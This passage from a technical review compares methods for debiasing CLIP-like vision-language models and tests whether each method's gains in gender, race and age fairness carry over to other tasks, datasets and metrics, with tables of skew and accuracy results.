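Ali and colleagues argue that existing fairness methods encourage either independence or diversity. Methods that only make the text neutral fit neither description well. The last column shows what 100 results from the collection of 700 men and 300 women would contain if each method fully achieved its aim.

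| Method | What it alters | Group labels needed | Men and women returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-clip | Image and text embeddings | To rank dimensions | 70 and 30 |
| DebiasLens | Either encoder's output, or both | To choose neurons | 70 and 30 |
| Fair PCA | Image and text embeddings | To fit the projection | 70 and 30 |
| Prompt-based projection | Text embeddings | None | No fixed mix |
| Closed-form solution | Image and text embeddings | None | No fixed mix |
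| Adversarial tokens | Queries | To train the tokens | 70 and 30 |
| SANER | Text embeddings | None | No fixed mix |
| Joint debiasing | Image and text embeddings | In the training texts | 70 and 30 |
| Merged queries | List of results | None | 50 and 50 |
| Selective debiasing | Text encoder, for one query | To estimate groups | 50 and 50 if sensitive |

Methods that alter only queries or text embeddings cannot change the captions of a system like ClipCap, which does not use CLIP's text encoder. Fair PCA, a linear projection, does alter ClipCap's input. But ClipCap's mapping network and GPT-2 are non-linear, so they could still use the gender information that the projection does not remove.

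## Testing whether a debiasing method carries over to other tasks and data

Developers usually fit a debiasing method on one face dataset, for one protected attribute, and report one bias score. Their users will type other queries, search other images and belong to groups that the fitting data didn't label. A method may still work after one of these changes but not after another, so evaluators have to test each change separately.

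| What changes | What stays the same | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fitted method, attribute and, if possible, pictures | Bias in labelling, search and captions, each with its own metric |
| Attribute | Fitted method, pictures and queries | Bias by race and age after debiasing for gender |
| Dataset | Fitted method, queries and metric | Bias on the fitting collection and on another kind of picture |
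| Fairness criterion | The model's outputs | An independence score and a diversity score for the same outputs |

Each comparison needs the original model's score under the new conditions and an accuracy check, because a useless model can still score well on bias. For example, if a method replaced every embedding with random numbers, searches would return men and women at roughly equal rates.

### Four methods compared across tasks

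Ali and colleagues tested CLIP-clip (keeping 400 or 256 of CLIP's 512 dimensions), fair PCA, Berg and colleagues' adversarial tokens, and merged queries. The table gives their results for gender with CLIP ViT-B/16. "Skew" means absolute skew with an equal target, and the IdenProf row gives the gap between men and women among correct results.

| Measure | CLIP | CLIP-clip, 400 | CLIP-clip, 256 | Fair PCA | Adversarial tokens | Merged queries |
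|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 63.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% | 63.8% | 63.2% | Not applicable |
| Car model accuracy | 65.6% | 59.7% | 50.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | Not applicable |
| Skew, FairFace top 10 | 2.47 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 2.12 | 0.08 |
| Skew, Flickr30K top 10 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 2.08 | 0.44 |
| Skew, COCO top 10 | 2.61 | 2.24 | 2.62 | 2.56 | Not tested | 0.36 |
| Gap, IdenProf top 10 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

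Fair PCA did well on most tasks with little loss in performance. It reduced demographic disparity in labelling for both gender and race, and its score fell by at most 0.8 percentage points on each of four object-labelling tests. After fair PCA, a linear classifier predicted gender from the embeddings with only 53% accuracy, which equals the share of men in FairFace. With CLIP-clip at 256 dimensions, gender could still be predicted with 91% accuracy, even though the method had removed half the embedding and lost more than a third of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy.

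The adversarial tokens preserved accuracy but barely reduced bias on Flickr30K, in either labelling or search. Ali and colleagues suggest that the released version gives too much weight to preserving CLIP's abilities. That version ranked the right picture in the top ten for 69% of Flickr30K captions, against 65% for CLIP, but this doesn't test general accuracy because Berg and colleagues had trained it on Flickr30K.

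Merged queries gave the most even gender mix in most of the searches. They don't help with labelling or captioning, because they produce no new embeddings. They also worked less well for race. In the top 100 results from FairFace, they lowered skew from 2.20 to 1.15, while fair PCA lowered it to 1.06.

The table has no row for captioning because Ali and colleagues checked debiased captions only on hand-picked images. They conclude that debiasing's effectiveness varies with the task. Their results don't support the stronger claim that debiasing fails to carry over, since fair PCA improved most of what they measured. Kleindessner and Russell, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop fair PCA, so a similar result from another team would be useful.

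For the Flickr30K and COCO rows, the researchers refitted CLIP-clip and fair PCA on training images from the same collection. Those results show that the procedure can work on other data, but not that a fitted method carries over. The IdenProf row does test transfer, because every fitted method had been fitted on FairFace's cropped faces. On IdenProf, fair PCA reduced the split from about nine to one to about three to one, and precision stayed at 98% or above. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how many men IdenProf contains.

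### Searches that return no people

Debiasing was hardest on COCO, where Fair PCA hardly changed the top ten and CLIP-clip with 400 dimensions raised skew in the top 100 from 1.46 to 2.23.

Part of the problem is that many results for queries about people showed no people, especially with CLIP-clip. These images count towards neither gender, so they would raise absolute skew without changing the balance between men and women if the researchers divided by all the images returned. Ali and colleagues also suspect the gender labels, which they took from captions. When they instead fitted fair PCA on CLIP's gender predictions, skew in the top ten fell to 1.68 and the searches returned more people.

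An evaluator should therefore report the share of results that contain a person. ImageNet accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model can recognise objects well and still return a photo of an empty street for the query "a funny person".

### Equal averages and a skewed top ten

Ali and colleagues tested whether fair PCA makes the groups' average similarities equal, using a statistical test that allows the groups to differ in spread. On FairFace, fair PCA left no significant gender difference in average similarity for 12 of 13 queries, including "nurse" and "CEO". But a difference in spread can still skew search results, as in the earlier example of four people.

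Suppose a collection has 5,000 people in each of two groups. Similarities to a query are normally distributed in both groups with the same average, but group B's spread is 1.3 times group A's. The table shows the number of images above various thresholds, measured in standard deviations of group A above the shared average.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Share from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
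| 1 | 793 | 1,104 | 58% |
| 2 | 114 | 310 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 31 | 136 | 81% |
| 3 | 7 | 53 | 89% |

A label whose threshold falls near the average would go to both groups equally, but group B would make up 81% of the top 167 images in a search. Equal averages therefore reduce bias more in common labels than in searches, and the imbalance grows as the search becomes more selective.

The FairFace results fit this pattern only in part. A random selection of ten faces would have a skew of about 0.34 on this metric, so fair PCA's 0.36 is about as low as a method that ignores gender can get. In the top 100, fair PCA scored 0.23, while a random selection would score about 0.10. A skew of 0.23 is roughly a 60:40 split, which a spread only 7% wider would produce in the example above. Comparing the standard deviations of each group's similarities for each query would show whether spread is the cause.

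### From adjectives to activities

Even within one task and one collection, a method may work for some queries and not others. In testing SANER, Hirota and colleagues searched FairFace with adjectives ("clever"), occupations ("doctor") and activities ("cooking"). An and colleagues added prompts based on stereotypes. These are the scores for gender on MaxSkew@1000, where 0 is an even split:

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
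|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 | 0.338 |
| Adversarial tokens | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.287 |
| Prompt-based projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | Not tested |
| DebiasLens, image encoder | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on ten concepts such as "good" and "smart". The tokens nearly halved bias for adjectives, reduced it by about a tenth for occupations and did not reduce it for activities. Berg and colleagues originally tested only adjectives, which could not have revealed these differences. SANER, which was trained on 170,624 captions of everyday scenes, reduced bias by about 60% for all three types. Hirota and colleagues think its more varied training text may be the reason. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ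 in many other ways.

The gains for SANER also held on PATA's everyday scenes, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%.

SANER's reductions in bias were smaller when the same text encoder was used in an image generator. With Stable Diffusion and prompts such as "a photo of a designer", the average imbalance corresponds to about 86% of images showing the majority gender before debiasing and 78% after. The researchers also specified a "female" or "male" worker in some prompts, an accuracy check that ImageNet can't provide. SANER always produced the requested gender, while with prompt-based projection only 58% of the images requested as female showed a woman.

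### Debiasing one attribute and measuring another

Debiasing for gender does not remove information about race. After Ali and colleagues applied fair PCA for gender, a linear classifier could still identify race 74% of the time and age 62% of the time, the same as before. Keeping this information is good for accuracy, but it means racial associations can still affect the results.

A method can also fail when a developer refits it for a new attribute. Hirota and colleagues found that prompt-based projection for race raised racial MaxSkew for occupations from 0.574 to 0.753.

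An and colleagues tested whether each of DebiasLens's "social neurons" affects only its own attribute. They switched off neurons for gender, age or race in the image encoder's autoencoder, and compared the results with switching off neurons at random. At full strength, MaxSkew changed as follows:

| Bias measured | Random neurons | Gender neurons | Age neurons | Race neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
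| Gender | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Age | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.878 |
| Race | 0.576 | 0.568 | 0.630 | 0.435 |

Switching off the age or race neurons clearly lowered the corresponding bias. Switching off the gender neurons lowered gender bias no more than switching off random ones, which suggests that the drop came from passing images through the autoencoder rather than from removing gender information. Switching off the age neurons also lowered gender bias, but it raised racial bias.

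Debiasing for several attributes at once is harder than debiasing for one. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* reports an age MaxSkew on FairFace of 0.657 for the original model, 0.608 when its method targets age alone and 0.649 when it targets gender, age and race together. For race, MaxSkew fell from 0.528 to 0.353 when the method targeted race alone, but the published scores imply that it fell only to about 0.47 with all three targets. A developer who needs to debias for all three can't assume that the gains reported for each attribute alone will hold when the method targets them together.

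### From one collection to another

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* directly tests transfer between datasets. Its method uses labelled images from a source dataset to estimate which group each search result belongs to. The table gives MaxSkew for age with CLIP ViT-B/16 when UTKFace is the source. Like UTKFace, FairFace contains faces, while FACET shows whole scenes.

| Method | UTKFace (source) | FairFace | FACET |
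|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.421 | 0.657 | 0.744 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.745 |
| Prompt-based projection | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.635 |
| Joint debiasing | 0.414 | 0.606 | 0.746 |
| Selective debiasing | 0.151 | 0.641 | 0.742 |

Selective debiasing removed 64% of the measured skew on UTKFace but only 2% on FairFace and almost none on FACET. Prompt-based projection raised skew on both face datasets, but it was the only method that helped noticeably on FACET. Someone who saw only the UTKFace results would choose selective debiasing and greatly overestimate how well it works on other images.

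The paper attributes the weak result on FACET to distance, low resolution and hidden faces, which make age harder to judge. This can't explain the failure on FairFace, where the pictures are close-ups. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the same transfer from UTKFace to FairFace lowered skew from 0.617 to 0.385. The reverse transfer, from FairFace to UTKFace, lowered ViT-B/16's skew from 0.421 to 0.245. Differences in how the datasets label age might matter, but no experiment in the paper isolates a cause.

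On FACET, selective debiasing lowered MaxSkew for gender from 0.478 to 0.053, while the other three methods left it between 0.456 and 0.460. This difference probably reflects FACET's gender mix more than better transfer. MaxSkew is measured here against an equal split, but 76% of the people in the single-person subset that other researchers use are men. If the mix here is similar, a search that ignored gender completely would still score about 0.42, so methods that aim to make results independent of gender have almost no room to improve.

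Selective debiasing aims for equal numbers of women and men, so it can reach much lower values. To reach them on such a collection, it has to return women at about three times the rate of men, which violates demographic parity. Selective debiasing differs from the other methods more in its criterion than in its robustness.

Most of the method's accuracy gain comes from imitating the larger ViT-L/14. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4% with that teacher, but only to 68.7% with a teacher the same size as the model. Gender skew on UTKFace was equally low with both teachers. The method took 467 milliseconds for a query it classified as sensitive, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for ordinary CLIP.

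### Two metrics for the same ranking

A result may not even carry over to another metric for the same criterion. On UTKFace, selective debiasing cut MaxSkew for age by almost two thirds, but NDKL, which gives more weight to top-ranked results, fell only from 0.229 to 0.226. With ViT-B/32, MaxSkew for age fell from 0.412 to 0.127, while NDKL rose from 0.253 to 0.283. For race, MaxSkew in the same model fell from 0.698 to 0.351, while NDKL rose from 0.213 to 0.281.

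Such results are unsurprising for a method that balances about a thousand images as a whole, because NDKL also depends on their order.

### Accuracy costs

Several papers use ImageNet accuracy to check general performance, but their baselines differ, so only the change from the same paper's baseline is informative. Unaltered CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 63.8% in Ali and colleagues' test, 65.4% in Hirota and colleagues' and 68.3% in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. Ali and colleagues used a single prompt template, which may explain their lower figure.

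How strongly a debiasing method is applied matters as much as which method is used. CLIP-clip lost 23.5 points in one setting of Ali and colleagues' comparison, but only 0.3 in the joint study when fitted for gender on FairFace, probably because the number of dimensions removed was different.

An and colleagues varied the strength of DebiasLens and measured accuracy on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes. These results are for gender:

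| Strength | Accuracy, image encoder | MaxSkew, image encoder | Accuracy, text encoder | MaxSkew, text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.188 | 99.1% | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 0.142 | 98.5% | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 0.117 | 96.3% | 0.092 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 0.106 | 87.8% | 0.132 |

They chose 0.6. In the image encoder, the two-point loss was a fivefold increase in the error rate, from 0.5% to 2.5%, on a test that CLIP almost never fails. A test with a thousand classes could show a larger loss. In the text encoder, going above 0.6 made both accuracy and bias worse.

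Applying a correction only where it is needed can avoid much of the loss of accuracy. In the selective method, correcting every query lowered ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%, while correcting only the queries judged sensitive kept it at 70.4%. Age skew was almost the same, at 0.149 and 0.151. But the sensitive queries were easy to identify in this test, since that mainly meant separating searches for people from ImageNet's object classes. A harder test would include queries about people that need no correction, such as "a woman in a red coat".

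### One number for accuracy and bias

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* proposes a combined score called ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation). With *a* for ImageNet accuracy as a fraction, it is the harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness term:

$$\mathrm{ABLE} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{a} + \dfrac{1}{\exp(-\mathrm{MaxSkew}@k)}}$$

ABLE is the harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness term, so it is low if either is low. For gender on FairFace, CLIP ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 0.683 and a MaxSkew of 0.218, which gives a fairness term of 0.804 and an ABLE of 0.739. The joint method raises ABLE to 0.784 because it lowers MaxSkew to 0.080 while accuracy falls only to 0.681.

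The joint method's gain of 0.045 covers about a fifth of the range possible at CLIP's accuracy. Gender MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2, so the fairness term never falls below 0.5. A model with CLIP's accuracy would score 0.577 if it returned only men for every query and 0.812 if its results were perfectly even.

Higher accuracy can also mask a model's bias in its ABLE score. The original ViT-L/14 has a higher ABLE (0.791) than the debiased ViT-B/16, even though its MaxSkew is more than twice as high (0.185 against 0.080).

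Both papers that report ABLE calculate it from the source dataset alone, which is its most serious weakness for testing transfer. For age, selective debiasing with UTKFace as the source raised ABLE from 0.670 to 0.774. When ABLE is recalculated with the FairFace results, it rises only from 0.589 to 0.603, and most of that increase comes from the gain in ImageNet accuracy. The joint paper does publish results on other datasets, and these are more informative than its combined score.

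### One formula for several tasks

Lian and colleagues make the most direct claim that a method carries over between tasks. They say their closed-form solution works for labelling, search and image generation. It needs no data for fitting, so it isn't tied to a particular face dataset. They tested it on CLIP ViT-L/14, and on Stable Diffusion for image generation.

| Test | Measure of bias | Before | After | Measure of quality | Before | After |
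|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, CelebA | Gap in true-positive rates | 45.0 points | 40.1 points | F1 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Roles, FACET | Gap in true-positive rates | 49.8 points | 47.5 points | F1 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Search, COCO | MaxSkew@1000 | 0.134 | 0.101 | Recall in top 5 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| Search, Flickr30K | MaxSkew@1000 | 0.203 | 0.118 | Recall in top 5 | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Image generation | Distance from equal shares | 0.479 | 0.397 | CLIP score | 32.8 | 24.2 |

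The gaps in the first two rows are for the worst class, averaged over pairs of groups. CelebA's groups combine gender with age, and COCO's combine gender with skin tone.

Bias fell in every row, which is better evidence of carry-over than most methods have. The reduction ranged from 42% of the skew on Flickr30K to 5% of the gap on FACET. The share of generated images showing the majority gender fell from roughly 84% to 78%, similar to SANER's result.

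Lian and colleagues say that their closed-form solution outperforms existing methods. Several of those methods reduced bias about as much, so its advantage is mostly that it loses less accuracy. CLIP-clip, for example, had slightly lower skew in both searches (0.099 and 0.117), but its recall on COCO dropped to 76.1%. The closed-form solution did less well in image generation, where CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell by about a quarter. On the five prompts with the lowest scores, human annotators still found the requested gender in 74.6% of images, compared with 75.4% before debiasing.

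They also argue that methods fitted on faces do badly on full-body scenes. Two such methods, SFID and FairerCLIP, slightly raised the average gap between men and women on FACET, from 8.9 points to 9.3 and 9.2. But one version of prompt-based projection also raised it, and that method uses no face data. CLIP-clip needs labelled images, yet it had the least skew in the searches. Face data may be part of the problem, but these results don't establish it.

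### Comparisons by rival teams

Each of the newer comparisons comes from a team presenting its own method. An and colleagues come closest to an outside check, because they reran older methods and published the results even where their own method lost. For the adversarial tokens, they measured 0.119 on adjectives, 0.298 on occupations and 0.193 on activities, almost the same as Hirota and colleagues had found. BEND-VLM, which adapts its correction to each query, beat DebiasLens on occupations (0.102) and activities (0.098). However, this team isn't fully independent of SANER's, since Yusuke Hirota and Ryo Hachiuma worked on both papers.

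Matching scores in two papers may also come from a single measurement. For gender and age, the scores for CLIP-clip, prompt-based projection and joint debiasing in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* match those in the earlier joint study to the last digit, so they are not a second test of these methods. The newer paper may also report a FairFace baseline as a UTKFace one. Its UTKFace table shows gender skew in ViT-L/14 falling from 0.185 to 0.055, but the joint study gives 0.185 as that model's score on FairFace and 0.066 as its score on UTKFace. If 0.066 is the right baseline, the method reduced skew by 0.011 instead of 0.130.
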